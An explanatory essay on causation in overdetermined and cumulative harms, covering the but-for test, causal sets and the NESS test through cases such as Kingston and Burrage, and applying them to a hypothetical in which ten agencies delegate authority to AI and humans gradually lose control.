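# Causation in overdetermined and cumulative harms, and whether the risk of AI disempowerment can be divided among single steps

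## Harms that many acts produce together

A harm is overdetermined when more causes were present than were needed to produce it, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. It is cumulative when it builds up from many contributions, each of which may be very small. Smog can be both. The usual test of whether an act caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. By that test, no single driver causes the smog, since the air would be just as bad if that driver stayed at home, even though the drivers together produce it.

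Lawyers have argued over such harms for more than a century, mostly in cases about fires, noise, dust and chemicals, and philosophers have treated them as a hard test for any theory of causation. The same problem has recently come up in writing about artificial intelligence, where some researchers fear that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of individually minor decisions to hand work and authority to AI systems.

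### Factual cause and legal responsibility

Courts in English-speaking countries ask two questions about causation. The first is whether the act was in fact among the causes of the harm (factual cause, or cause in fact). The second is whether the law should hold the actor responsible for a harm that came about in that way (proximate or legal cause). CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American casebook, calls the first question descriptive and the second normative. *Regina v. Blaue*, an English criminal case used as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, shows the difference. A man stabbed a woman, who refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that the refusal would kill her, and she died. The stabbing plainly contributed to her death, but whether the attacker should answer for it, given her refusal, is a separate question. The American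 Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential statement of American law on civil wrongs, replaces the phrase "legal cause" with "scope of liability", partly to keep the two questions apart.

Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, argues that when each of several causes was enough to produce a harm, courts cannot settle even factual cause from the facts alone and must rely on policy. Who pays is a separate question. When several wrongdoers together cause an indivisible harm, a court may order any one of them to compensate the victim in full, which lawyers call joint and several liability. A judgment for the full amount therefore does not show how much of the harm that defendant produced.

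A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and sufficient if the outcome was bound to follow once it was present. In Fischer's example, a spark lands on a dry leaf, which burns only if there is oxygen in the air and the weather is favourable. The spark is necessary for this fire, but it is sufficient only in combination with the oxygen, the dryness and many other conditions. Strictly, no event has a single cause, and when people call one act sufficient, they nearly always mean sufficient given the circumstances already in place.

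A harm can have many causes under the but-for test, the law's standard test of factual cause. An act passes the test if the outcome would not have happened without it, and any number of acts can pass. A University of Western Ontario course note compares two old cases to show where the test runs into difficulty. In *Lambton v. Mellish*, each of two defendants' acts was necessary for the injury and only the two together were sufficient, so both pass. In *Corey v. Havener*, each act was sufficient by itself, which means that neither was necessary and neither passes the test.

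### Four structures

*Corey v. Havener*, which reached Massachusetts's highest court in 1902, is a case of duplicate causes. According to VanHofwegen's paper of the same name, two men on motor tricycles sped past Henry Corey, one on either side, and startled his horse. Corey was hurt and sued both. The men asked the judge to tell the jury that neither was liable if the horse would have been frightened without him. If each machine was enough on its own to frighten the horse, that instruction would have let both men off. The judge refused, and the jury found that both had contributed.

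When two or more wrongdoers each did enough to cause a harm, courts universally hold each of them liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers agree less about such cases. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, considers two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same instant, and asks whether each throw caused the window to shatter or only the two throws together did. David Lewis and J. L. Mackie had leaned towards the second answer. Schaffer argues that each throw was a cause because each has the features people expect of a cause. Anyone who learns that one rock was flying at the window, hard and on target, can predict and explain the breakage, and a vandal would not persuade a judge by pleading that the other rock would have broken the window anyway.

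In preemption, one cause brings the outcome about before a second, which would have sufficed, can take effect. In the standard case, the defendant's fire burns down a house shortly before another fire, just as large, arrives. Almost everyone says that the first fire destroyed the house and the second did not. Yet if either fire had been absent, the other would still have burned the house, as with duplicates. The two kinds of case differ in the order of events, which a test that only removes one act at a time does not detect. Fischer mentions a variant in which the first fire kills the owner and the second would have killed him three days later. This raises the question of who caused the loss of what the owner would have earned after those three days, which Fischer sets aside as a different problem from his own.

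A third structure is the threshold harm, which occurs once contributions reach a certain total. The but-for test works when the total only just reaches the threshold, because each contribution was then necessary, but it fails when the total goes well past it. In a large example from the Covid-19 pandemic, many British businesses had insurance against losses that followed a case of notifiable disease within a set distance of their premises, typically 25 miles. When the government closed those premises in March 2020, insurers argued that the cases within range of any one business had made no difference, because the cases elsewhere would have led to the closures anyway. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). It held that every case of Covid-19 that had occurred by the date of a government measure was an equally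 effective cause of that measure, although no case was necessary or sufficient on its own. It also refused to weigh the cases within range against those outside it, so a single case within range was enough to establish the causal link the policies required.

The Court of Appeal's *London International Exhibition Centre v Allianz* (2024) extended the reasoning to policies that covered disease only on the insured premises themselves. One infected person at a hairdresser's in Basingstoke can therefore count as a cause of a national lockdown, at a time when the government's scientific advisers thought 5,000 to 10,000 new infections a day possible. The decisions are good evidence that judges can find this idea of a cause workable, but weaker evidence about causation in general. The Supreme Court described its conclusion as one about the legal effect of these contracts on these facts, and it relied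 heavily on what the parties to such a policy could reasonably have meant. Nor did anybody know how many infections would have triggered a lockdown, if there was a definite threshold.

The last structure is graded harm, which grows with each contribution. For example, ten farms might pump from one aquifer, each lowering the water table by ten centimetres, with every extra centimetre making water more expensive to pump. If one farm had not pumped, the water table would have been ten centimetres higher and everyone's costs slightly lower. The but-for test works here if it is applied to that farm's ten centimetres rather than the whole metre. The main difficulty is whether a contribution can be so small that it should not count.

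The same pumping can fit two structures at once. Suppose a village in the district has a shallow well that runs dry when the water table has fallen by sixty centimetres. The farms do graded harm when it is measured by pumping costs, but for the well they pass a threshold, and would still pass it if four of them stopped pumping, so no single farm made the difference to whether the well ran dry. Which structure applies depends on the outcome under discussion, and much disagreement about small contributions arises because people have different outcomes in mind.

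### Gradual disempowerment and the ten-agency example

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, developed the concept of gradual disempowerment, a lasting loss of human influence over society through many incremental transfers of work and decisions to AI. They contrast it with the more familiar scenario of a sudden takeover. On their account, people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with human wishes by voting and choosing what to buy, and by supplying the labour and thought these systems need to run. AI that replaces people weakens both kinds of influence, and a loss in one domain can speed up losses in another, as when economic power shapes political decisions. They argue that this process could end in a loss that is effectively irreversible. Their argument is about mechanisms, and how likely the outcome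 is remains open.

Disempowerment of this kind would come about through delegation steps, which are single decisions that each move some authority from people to an AI system. A risk analyst would like to assign each step a share of the risk, because organisations take these decisions one at a time. An office considering whether to let an AI system settle benefit claims can estimate the money and waiting time it would save, but it cannot include a danger that is attributed only to "the overall trend". Without a figure for its own step, the office will probably count the risk as zero, and other offices will probably do the same. A figure would also help a regulator with limited staff choose which steps to examine first, and it would give an insurer or a legislature a basis for a charge. All of this assumes that the total risk can be divided among the steps, and the history of other harms that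 follow this pattern gives some reason to doubt that.

In an invented case simple enough to calculate with, ten agencies can each give an AI system the final say over their decisions. Humans lose control if any six or more agencies do so, and keep it otherwise. All ten delegate at the same time.

This ten-agency example is, like the village well, a threshold harm with more contributions than it needs. The loss takes six delegations, so no agency's decision was sufficient for it, and none was necessary, since the other nine would still have caused it. Because all ten agencies acted at the same time, no decision preempted another. Had they delegated one after another, the sixth delegation would have completed the loss and the last four, like the second fire, would have come too late to contribute.

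The example leaves out at least three things that matter in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. First, the ten decisions do not influence each other. In practice, an agency that delegates may make the next one readier to follow, because suppliers, staff and habits adapt, so a single early step could do harm through all the later ones it encourages. Second, the example gives every agency equal weight, but a treasury or an army surely counts for more than an office that licenses fishing boats. The law has no settled answer for very unequal contributions. When one attacker stabs a victim mortally and another inflicts a lesser wound at the same moment, courts reliably hold the first liable for the death, but their treatment of the second is inconsistent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Third, an agency in the example cannot take its authority back, although a real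 one might be able to for years before the arrangement became hard to reverse. The sharp threshold at six is also artificial, since human influence may well decline gradually.

### Three questions about one step

The question of how much one of the ten agencies had to do with the loss of control could be about whether its step was a cause, how large its share was, or how much preventing the step would have lowered the probability of the outcome. People tend to treat these as the same question, perhaps because the answers agree in ordinary cases. If a lone vandal throws a rock through a window that was otherwise safe, the throw was a cause, the vandal's share is all of the damage, and preventing the throw would have saved the window.

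With duplicate causes, three questions can have different answers: whether each act was a cause, what share of the harm belongs to it, and how much stopping it alone would have lowered the probability of harm. In *Corey v. Havener*, the jury found that each driver was a cause of the accident. Half each seems a natural division, since nothing distinguishes the two men. But if either tricycle was certain to startle the horse, stopping just one driver would not have lowered the probability of the accident. These three answers do not contradict each other. Schaffer accepts that an overdetermining cause does not raise the probability of its effect, because the other cause has already made the effect certain, but he denies that this stops it from being a cause.

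Preemption can make the answers differ even more, as another of Schaffer's cases shows. A bold vandal with a weak arm throws a rock at a window, so a timid vandal with a strong arm, who would otherwise have thrown, holds back. Suppose, using invented figures, that the weak throw has a 40 per cent chance of breaking the window and the strong one would have a 90 per cent chance. The window breaks. The weak throw was a cause, and the entire share belongs to it because no other rock touched the glass. Yet preventing it would have raised the chance of a broken window from 40 to 90 per cent.

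The risk analyst is answering the third question, which requires specifying a baseline and a time. The baseline is what is assumed to happen in place of the step. An agency that refrains might keep its human officials, or it might buy a slightly different AI system a month later. The time matters because the analyst does not know how many of the other nine agencies will delegate until they have decided, after which no uncertainty remains. A court can say that an act which did happen was one of the causes without settling either detail. In the Covid-19 litigation, the insurers used an answer to the third question to answer the first. They argued that local infections had not caused the closures because the closures would have happened anyway.

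## The but-for test and why it fails

Robertson, in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, breaks the but-for test into four steps:

1. Identify the injury.
2. Identify the conduct that the claimant says was wrongful.
3. Imagine that the defendant had acted lawfully, and change nothing else.
4. Ask whether the injury would probably still have happened.

If it would not, the wrongful conduct was a cause.

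The imagined change should be the smallest one that makes the conduct lawful. In *Factual Causation*, Stapleton gives the example of a driver who hits a child while doing 40 miles an hour, where 30 would have been reasonable. The court should compare this with driving at 30, not with staying at home, because only the extra speed was wrongful. Fischer makes the same point with a steam locomotive that starts a fire because it has no spark arrester. If the wrong was running any train in such dangerous weather, a court imagines no train, but if the wrong was the missing arrester, it imagines the same train with the device and asks whether the device would have stopped that spark. The answer is easy if arresters catch 99.9 per cent of sparks and much less certain if they catch 70 per cent, although a claimant in a civil case only has to show that the device would more likely than not have stopped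 it.

"Change nothing else" has an exception for how other people would have responded to the lawful conduct. If a manufacturer failed to warn the railway to fit an arrester, the court has to ask whether the railway would have read the warning and acted on it. But the court holds fixed whatever did not depend on the defendant's conduct, including wrongs that other people committed independently. Most of the problems with the test come from holding those wrongs fixed.

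### Why courts value it

According to Stapleton, courts everywhere accept that an act which passes the but-for test is a cause. German courts start from the same test. The test is attractive partly because it matches ordinary speech. Robertson points out that "Did I wake you?" means "Would you have gone on sleeping if I hadn't dropped my shoe?"

The test also screens out carelessness that made no difference. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case *Doull v. Foster* (2021), Laura Doull had gone to a medical practice three times in the spring of 2011 because she was short of breath. A nurse practitioner put it down to asthma and allergies, but Doull had blood clots in her lungs, and she later died of a heart and lung disease that such clots can cause. The jury found that the nurse practitioner had been negligent in missing the clots, but that this had not caused the death. A defence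 expert had testified that the disease was already so advanced that a diagnosis that spring would have changed nothing. The court thought the test most useful in cases like this one, where the claimant alleges several causes and the jury has to decide which of them mattered.

### Two fires and ten agencies

The but-for test fails when something else would have done the same damage at the same time. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Nw. Ry. Co.* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire northeast of the plaintiff's property, and a second fire, of unknown origin, came from the northwest. The fires met 940 feet north of the property and then burned it. Either fire alone would have burned the property, so under the but-for test neither was a cause.

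The court nevertheless held the railway liable for the whole loss. It reasoned that if two wrongdoers could each escape liability by pointing to the other, the innocent owner would recover nothing. It would have excused a railway whose fire had joined one started by lightning, or one so much larger that it engulfed the railway's fire. The exception for lightning suggests that the judges were considering fairness as well as causation. Whether a person or lightning started the northwest fire does not change what the northeast fire did to the property, though it may well affect who should bear the loss.

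The other famous case is *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920). According to a summary for law students, Casebriefsco's *Anderson v. Minneapolis St.P. & S.St. M. R.R. Co*, the plaintiff said a locomotive had set fire to a bog near his land in August 1918. The fire smouldered until 12 October, then flared up and burned his property shortly before one of the great fires then sweeping northeastern Minnesota arrived. The railway blamed the larger fire. The trial judge told the jurors to ask whether the railway's fire was "a material or substantial element" in the damage if the fires had mingled. The state's supreme court approved that instruction, according to Casebriefs' summary.

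The but-for test fails in the ten-agency example in the same way as it does for the fires in *Kingston*. If the officials of any one agency had kept the final say, the other nine delegations would still have been enough, so under the test none of the ten decisions caused the loss, although together they plainly produced it. If only six agencies had delegated, all six decisions would have been causes under the test, but if a seventh agency had also delegated, none would have been.

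### Describing the harm more precisely

One way to save the test is to change the description of the harm. On the plaintiff's account in *Anderson*, he would have lost his property that day even without the bog fire, but a little later. If the harm is the destruction of the property at that particular hour, the bog fire was necessary for it and the great fire was not. Specifying the time of the harm can therefore distinguish a fire that arrives first from one that arrives after the property has burned.

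The same reasoning applies to the ten agencies if they delegate one at a time. Suppose one delegates each month, so that humans lose control in the sixth month. If any one of the first six had refrained and the others had kept to their dates, humans would have lost control in the seventh month. Each of the first six was therefore a but-for cause of humans losing control in the sixth month, and the last four were not.

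But this reduces the harm to something the victims are not complaining about. Each of those six agencies has caused the loss to come one month sooner, and the railway in *Anderson* has deprived a landowner of his property for however long the great fire would have taken to arrive.

Specifying when the harm occurred also doesn't help when the causes act together, as in *Kingston*, or when all ten agencies delegate at once. A more detailed description could include the heat or direction of the flames, but then far too much counts as a cause. For example, a neighbour who wets the roof and delays the fire by a minute becomes a cause of the house burning down at 4.01. Describing the harm as "destruction by two fires" or "loss of control through ten delegations" makes every contributor necessary, but only because the description already includes them.

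Describing the harm in more detail is legitimate when the added detail matters in its own right. If control is harder to win back from ten AI systems than from nine, each agency is a but-for cause of that extra difficulty. But the extra difficulty is a graded harm, and the threshold harm of losing control in the first place still has no but-for cause.

### Testing the group as a whole

Another way to save the test is to apply it to all the acts together. The property would have survived without the two fires, and humans would have kept control without the ten delegations. Prosser and Keeton's textbook on torts proposed a similar rule in 1984. Under that rule, the conduct of each of several people was a cause if their combined conduct was a but-for cause and testing them one by one would absolve them all.

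The rule gives the answer most people want for *Kingston* and for the ten agencies. It also matches how the but-for test already works when one party is responsible for all the acts. The jury in *Kingston* found that the railway set both fires, although the court thought the evidence supported only one of the findings. If the railway had set both, its conduct would have passed the but-for test. If a single ministry had ordered all ten agencies to delegate, its order would likewise be a but-for cause of the loss.

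With separate actors, someone has to decide who is in the group. A public library that bought an AI catalogue in the same year could be added to the ten agencies, and humans would still have kept control if none of the eleven had acted. To keep the library out, the rule could allow only groups with no unnecessary members. Stopping any five of the ten agencies would have been enough to prevent the loss, so every agency belongs to such a group and the library belongs to none. But this rule still fails in cases of preemption. When one fire burns down a house and another arrives an hour later, only the absence of both would have saved the house, so the rule counts the late fire as a cause of damage it did not do. The textbook's wording requires each person's conduct to be "so related" to the event, which may be meant to exclude such cases, but then that phrase, rather than the test, determines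 whose conduct counts as a cause.

A group test also needs a reason to hold one member responsible for what all of them did. Courts have traditionally found that reason in a common plan. In Robertson's example, eight boys play a dangerous game of throwing rocks, and one rock hits a bystander. Each boy either threw that rock or helped to bring about the throw, so it does not matter that nobody knows who threw it. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case of 1904, 26 mill owners each put a trivial amount of pollution into a creek, and together they made it stinking and useless. The owners had no agreement, but the court said it could infer one because each owner knew what the others were doing and what the combined result would be. Robertson calls this fictional agreement "deemed" concerted action.

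In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a group test in criminal law. Joshua Banka, a long-term drug user, died in April 2010 after a binge that included heroin bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant supplied. Banka had several other drugs in his body, including oxycodone. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to his death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. The government argued that it was enough for the heroin to be part of a mixture of drugs that was itself a but-for cause.

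At the U.S. Supreme Court's hearing in the case, Justice Elena Kagan described a hypothetical man who receives more drops of poison than the two needed to kill him. Burrage's lawyer agreed that no single drop would be a but-for cause. The Court nonetheless ruled for Burrage on the 20-year minimum. It held that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation, and that a court should not stretch a criminal statute against the defendant. It also noted that, as of 1984, no judicial opinion had approved the rule in Prosser and Keeton's textbook. Justice Antonin Scalia also raised a practical objection in the Court's opinion. One expert had said that the death would have been much less likely without the heroin, and Scalia asked whether a drug would have to make a death 50 per cent likelier to count as a cause, or 15 per cent, or only five.

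*Burrage* is narrower than it may look. The justices were interpreting two words in a criminal statute, and they expressly left open what should happen when each of two causes would have been enough on its own to cause the harm. No one had shown that Banka's death was overdetermined; the experts did not know whether the other drugs would have killed him.

### From "substantial factor" to causal sets

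For most of the twentieth century, American courts decided cases about merging fires by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, traces the phrase to Jeremiah Smith, a law professor who proposed it as a test of how far legal responsibility should extend and accepted but-for as the test of factual cause. According to Stapleton, *Anderson* was the first American case to use it. The first two *Restatements* of tort law then applied it to factual cause when two forces were active and each was enough to cause the harm by itself.

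In that narrow form the test is useful. Robertson's example is *Sanders v. American Body Armor*, in which two bullets hit a police officer within a split second of each other. Both wounds were fatal. A properly working vest would have stopped the bullet that hit his chest, but not the one that hit his abdomen. An appeal court refused to excuse the vest's maker on the ground that the other bullet would have killed the officer anyway, but it ruled for the maker for a different reason.

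The narrow form does not cover the ten agencies, because none of their delegations was sufficient alone. The *Restatements* also used the phrase for legal cause and as a label for but-for causation itself, and many courts came to use it whenever a case involved several causes. The Massachusetts court complained that it could be too strict, since jurors might excuse a necessary cause because it seemed small, and too lenient, since they might blame serious negligence without asking whether it had any effect. A jury considering one delegation out of ten would have to decide, without guidance, whether a tenth is "substantial".

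The *Restatement Third* drops the phrase. Section 26 makes the but-for test the general rule, and Section 27 adds an exception. If several acts occur and each, without the others, would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time, each is a factual cause. This covers the two fires. Section 27 alone does not cover the ten agencies, since one delegation without the others would have had no effect on human control.

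Comment f of the official commentary goes further. An act that could not cause the harm alone can still be a factual cause if it is necessary to at least one "causal set", a group of acts and conditions that together suffice for the harm. Robertson applies this to *Warren* by supposing that it took 20 of the 26 mills to ruin the creek. Any mill and 19 others form a set that would not be enough without that mill, so all 26 were causes. Likewise, each of the ten agencies forms a set of six with five others, so all ten were causes of the loss of control.

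Robertson thinks this goes too far. In his counterexample, eight people lean carelessly on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. Seven of them each supply 33 per cent of the force needed, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1 per cent. Any three of the seven supply 99 per cent, so Harriet completes a causal set and is a factual cause, although the car would have rolled off without her. Under the *Restatement*, a court can still excuse a trivial contributor when it decides the scope of liability. Robertson would rather say that Harriet was never a cause. He also reported in 2009 that he had found no judicial decision that used causal sets.

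The court in *Doull* took up these ideas cautiously. It abandoned the substantial-factor test for most negligence cases and kept the but-for test even where the claimant alleges several causes. For the rare case with two sufficient causes, trial judges are to tell jurors about the two fires and explain that an act "fully capable" of causing the harm counts as a cause. In a footnote, the court treats causal sets as an optional aid to thinking and insists that a defendant is a factual cause only if the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct. Under this approach, ten defendants in the position of the ten agencies would probably escape liability.

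The court left the law unchanged for asbestos and other toxic-exposure cases, where Massachusetts juries can still consider whether an exposure was a substantial contributing factor. The judges saw a different problem of proof in these cases, since some exposures may well have been necessary for the disease but a claimant can rarely prove which. They declined to decide without full argument whether to keep the old test there, and warned that their hesitation was not an endorsement of it. Two of the five judges agreed with the outcome but objected to changing the test because they expected the change to hurt people with good claims.

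### Is a cause something that was necessary?

Weigand, who later argued *Doull* for the defendants, defends the but-for test on grounds of individual responsibility. In Weigand's view, people should pay for harm only if their own wrongdoing made a difference to it, but comment f allows liability for conduct that was neither necessary nor sufficient. Some complain that the test makes jurors speculate about imaginary worlds, and Weigand replies that people answer such questions many times a day, usually without noticing. Weigand considers the awkward cases unusual and thinks courts can handle them by looking for concerted or concurrent activity, or by making strictly limited exceptions.

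Such tools do not cover the ten agencies, which had no common plan. Robertson mentions a cleverer device, which the torts scholar William Prosser suggested for a 1928 Alabama case. A company had hired out a car with no brakes to a driver who never tried to brake, so neither fault was necessary for the crash. Prosser proposed treating the victim's lost claim against the driver as the harm. If the car had had brakes, the victim could have sued the driver, and the company's negligence destroyed that claim. This approach stays within the but-for test, though hardly any court has adopted it. It would work if only seven agencies had delegated, because without any one of them, each of the other six would have been a but-for cause. It fails with ten because removing one leaves nine, which is still too many for any of them to have been necessary, so there is no lost claim.

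Stapleton objects that necessity was never the basic idea of causation. Suppose all five members of a club's committee vote to expel someone, each in breach of duty, when three votes would have been enough. No single vote was necessary or sufficient, but it would be strange to deny that each contributed to the expulsion. Stapleton would therefore count anything that contributes to an outcome as a factual cause, and treats whether it contributed as a question of fact rather than policy.

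Scalia's opinion in *Burrage* contains an example that supports the but-for test. Anyone would say that a baseball team's 1–0 victory resulted from its home run in the first inning, but they would not say this if the team had won 5–2. The 5–2 game has the same structure as Stapleton's vote, because three runs were enough to win, the team scored five, and no single run was necessary. The difference may come from the wording. A sports reporter who writes that a victory "resulted from" one run is telling readers what was decisive, and most fans would still agree that the early home run contributed to a 5–2 win. If so, Scalia's example is good evidence about the phrase in the statute but much weaker evidence about causation.

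"Contributes" is no clearer than "substantial factor" without a test for it. Under Richard Wright's NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Stapleton later proposed an "extended but-for test" as a simpler alternative. In *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, Wright also separates two questions that the but-for test combines. Whether an act contributed to an outcome depends on the laws of nature and what actually happened. Whether the victim would have been no worse off without the act may limit what the defendant has to pay. On this view, each of the ten agencies was a cause of the loss of control. An agency that objects that the loss would have happened anyway, as AI developers sometimes do about their own systems, is arguing about its liability.

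## The NESS test

Wright named the NESS test in 1985, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace the idea behind it to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Ingeborg Puppe, a German legal scholar, had published essentially the same test in 1980, and for many years she and Wright did not know of each other's work.

### From Mill to Wright

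In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill argued that an effect hardly ever follows from one condition alone. It follows from a set of conditions that together are sufficient, but would not be if any one were missing. People call one of these conditions "the cause" and treat the rest as background, but their choice depends on their purposes, and Mill saw no scientific basis for it. He knew that an effect such as death can come about in several ways, but he assumed that only one sufficient set would be present on any occasion. If that were always true, every member of the set would be necessary for the effect and the but-for test would never fail. Two merging fires are a counterexample, because each fire belongs to its own sufficient set.

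H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré dropped Mill's assumption in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They accepted that several sufficient sets can be present at once, and treated a condition as causally relevant if at least one of those sets would be insufficient without it. Lawyers mostly overlooked this idea, which Hart and Honoré discussed only briefly. Most of their book is about how ordinary speakers pick out one or two relevant conditions as "the" cause.

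Philosophers tend to credit J. L. Mackie instead. In 1965 he described a cause as an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. For example, a short circuit cannot burn down a house by itself, but it can if there is dry timber nearby and no sprinkler. Those other conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit, although a different combination could also have burned the house down. Mackie used this idea to describe general causal laws. For particular events he went back to the but-for test, so he would not call either of two merging fires a cause.

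In 1985, Wright applied Hart and Honoré's idea to particular events and extended it to contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient alone. In 1988, he distinguished three strengths of necessity. A condition is strictly necessary if the effect never occurs without it, and strongly necessary if the effect would not have occurred without it on this occasion, which is the but-for test. It is weakly necessary if it belonged to a set of conditions that was actually present and was sufficient for the effect, but would not have been sufficient without it. Wright argues that a cause only has to be necessary in this weak sense. In 2011, he replied to critics by explaining what "sufficient" has to mean. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright 2021) answers further criticisms, then addresses the separate problem of dividing liability among the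 causes the test identifies.

### Three drops and ten agencies

In the 2011 wording, which Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, quotes, a cause must be "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions", and that set must have been enough to produce the effect. In practice the test has four steps:

1. List the conditions that actually existed before the outcome.
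2. Choose some of them that were together sufficient for it.
3. Take the act in question out of that set.
4. Check whether the remaining conditions would still suffice. If they would not, the act was a cause. If they would, try a different set.

An act fails the test only if no set can be found in which it is necessary.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each put a drop of poison into a man's drink, and two drops are enough to kill him. Ann's and Ben's drops are a sufficient set, together with background facts such as the man's drinking the mixture and having no antidote. Without Ann's drop, that set contains only one drop, which is not enough, so her drop was a cause of his death. Her drop is not necessary to the set containing all three drops, because the other two would still be fatal, but the test requires only one sufficient set to which it is necessary. The same reasoning applies to Ben's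 and Carla's drops.

The but-for test gives a different answer because it keeps Carla's drop in the glass while removing Ann's. The NESS test leaves Carla's drop out of the set, but Wright and Puppe argue that omitting a condition does not mean assuming that it did not exist. Anyone using the test must still check that the omitted conditions did not interfere. If Carla's drop had made the drink so bitter that the man spat it out, Ann's and Ben's drops would not have killed him.

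Each of the ten agencies passes the NESS test, as it did the *Restatement*'s test of causal sets, because it completes a sufficient set of six with any five others. Each agency belongs to 126 of the 210 possible sets of six, and belonging to one is enough to make it a cause, so all ten caused the loss. The library that bought an AI catalogue did not, because adding the catalogue to five delegations does not make them sufficient, and six are sufficient without it.

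If only six agencies had delegated, only one set of delegations would have been sufficient, and the but-for test would have given the same result as the NESS test. Wright and Puppe regard the but-for test as a special case of the NESS test that works when only one set is sufficient.

Under the NESS test, each of the ten agencies is a cause whether the threshold is six delegations or any other number from one to ten. Each agency's delegation belongs to some set just large enough to end human control, and that set would be too small without it. This is useful because nobody knows where a real threshold would be. But it also means the result carries little information, since an agency is equally a cause whether its delegation could have ended human control by itself or needed nine others.

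### Preemption and completed processes

When one fire burns down a house before another arrives, the late fire does not belong to any sufficient set, even though it was large enough to destroy the house and was heading for it. A fire can only burn down a house that is still standing when it arrives, and that condition was missing. Unlike Prosser and Keeton's group test, the NESS test can therefore exclude the late fire without a separate rule.

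Likewise, if the ten agencies delegate one after another, the seventh delegation cannot replace one of the first six in a sufficient set, because a delegation can cause a loss of control only if it takes effect while humans still have control.

This only works if "sufficient" has a fairly strict meaning. Wright and Puppe imagine a woman who drinks a lethal poison that has no antidote and will kill her within several hours. Before it does, someone cuts off her head with an axe. Given the poison and the laws of nature, one could have predicted with certainty that she would be dead by the next day. If sufficiency meant only that, the poisoning would count as a cause of her death. Wright calls this weaker relation lawful sufficiency. For causation he requires causal sufficiency, which means that all the conditions of a causal law were actually present. Death by poisoning requires the victim to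 stay alive until the poison kills her, and the beheading removed that condition.

Checking whether a process was completed is also more reliable than specifying the time of the harm. Wright and Puppe mention a puzzle about a traveller in a desert. One enemy poisons the water in his canteen, and another, unaware of the poison, empties it. The traveller dies of thirst. The poison was not a cause because he never drank it. Someone who looks for whatever made him die sooner will not find the cause, since emptying the canteen may have prolonged his life.

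### Does the definition go round in a circle?

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, argue that this stricter meaning creates a problem for Wright. They define a condition as lawfully sufficient for an outcome when the outcome follows logically from the condition and the laws of nature. A condition can be lawfully sufficient for an outcome without causing it. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun imply the height of the pole, but the shadow does not cause the pole's height.

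Fumerton and Kress take their main example from Wright. A bridge collapses and blocks a river, which makes a ship late for port. Another bridge upstream has also collapsed and would have stopped the ship anyway. Wright said that the upstream bridge did not cause the delay, because the ship never reached it. Fumerton and Kress reply that the upstream bridge blocked the only channel, that the ship was below it, and that ships cannot get through a blocked channel. Those facts imply that the ship would be late, whether or not it reached that bridge. If lawful sufficiency is enough, the upstream bridge passes the NESS test. Wright can exclude it by requiring causal sufficiency, but then he is using causal laws to define causation, and his critics will say that the definition is circular.

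In 2011 Wright replied that causal laws, unlike other regularities, have a direction. When all the conditions in the "if" part of such a law are present, they bring about the "then" part, and not the other way round. This answers the flagpole example, and it also rules out the upstream bridge as a cause if the relevant law is about ships that reach an obstruction. It probably does not answer the general objection, because Wright explains the direction by saying that one side causes the other.

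This limitation is a problem for a philosopher who hopes to explain causation in terms of something else. It matters less to a judge, who already knows how fallen bridges delay ships and only needs to find out whether one did so on this occasion. Fumerton and Kress themselves accept that a test based on causal sufficiency could still be valuable for that purpose. The limitation is more serious for AI, because nobody knows the general laws by which delegation erodes human control. The ten-agency example stipulates such a law, and without it the test could not be applied.

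Fumerton and Kress also object that the test does not allow for chance. In their example, someone plants a bomb at a house, with a trigger that depends on the decay of a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years. It explodes after five minutes. Nothing that existed beforehand was sufficient for the explosion, so planting the bomb fails the NESS test, although it passes the but-for test. If a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb timed to go off ten minutes later, planting the random bomb would fail both tests, though that bomb obviously destroyed the house.

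Puppe has proposed amending the NESS test for processes that are partly random, as she thinks the development of cancer is. Under her amendment, anything that raised the objective probability of a result can count as a cause once the result occurs. Wright rejects this because it would make every risk factor a cause of the harm that followed. If delegation steps only make a loss of control more likely, instead of adding up to a fixed total, the test would need an amendment of this kind, and Puppe and Wright, its two main defenders, do not agree on one.

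### Small contributions and omissions

Some critics think that the test admits too many causes. Harriet, who supplied 1 per cent of the force in Robertson's example of the car on the mountain, passes it, and Wright would count some contributors who seem even less important. Suppose that 20 litres of waste are enough to poison a stream, and that one factory releases 20 litres and another 10. The smaller factory seems to have added nothing, because the larger factory's waste was both necessary and sufficient. Wright would still count the smaller factory as a cause, because the larger one released *at least* 10 litres, and that amount is sufficient only together with the smaller factory's 10 litres.

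Wright allows the larger factory's discharge to be divided in this way because the effect on the stream depends on the total amount of waste, whoever supplied it. If three factories had released 10 litres each, most people would call all three causes, and he does not see why it should matter that two of those shares came from one factory. Puppe disagrees. She thinks each contribution must enter the set at its actual size, so she does not count the smaller factory as a cause.

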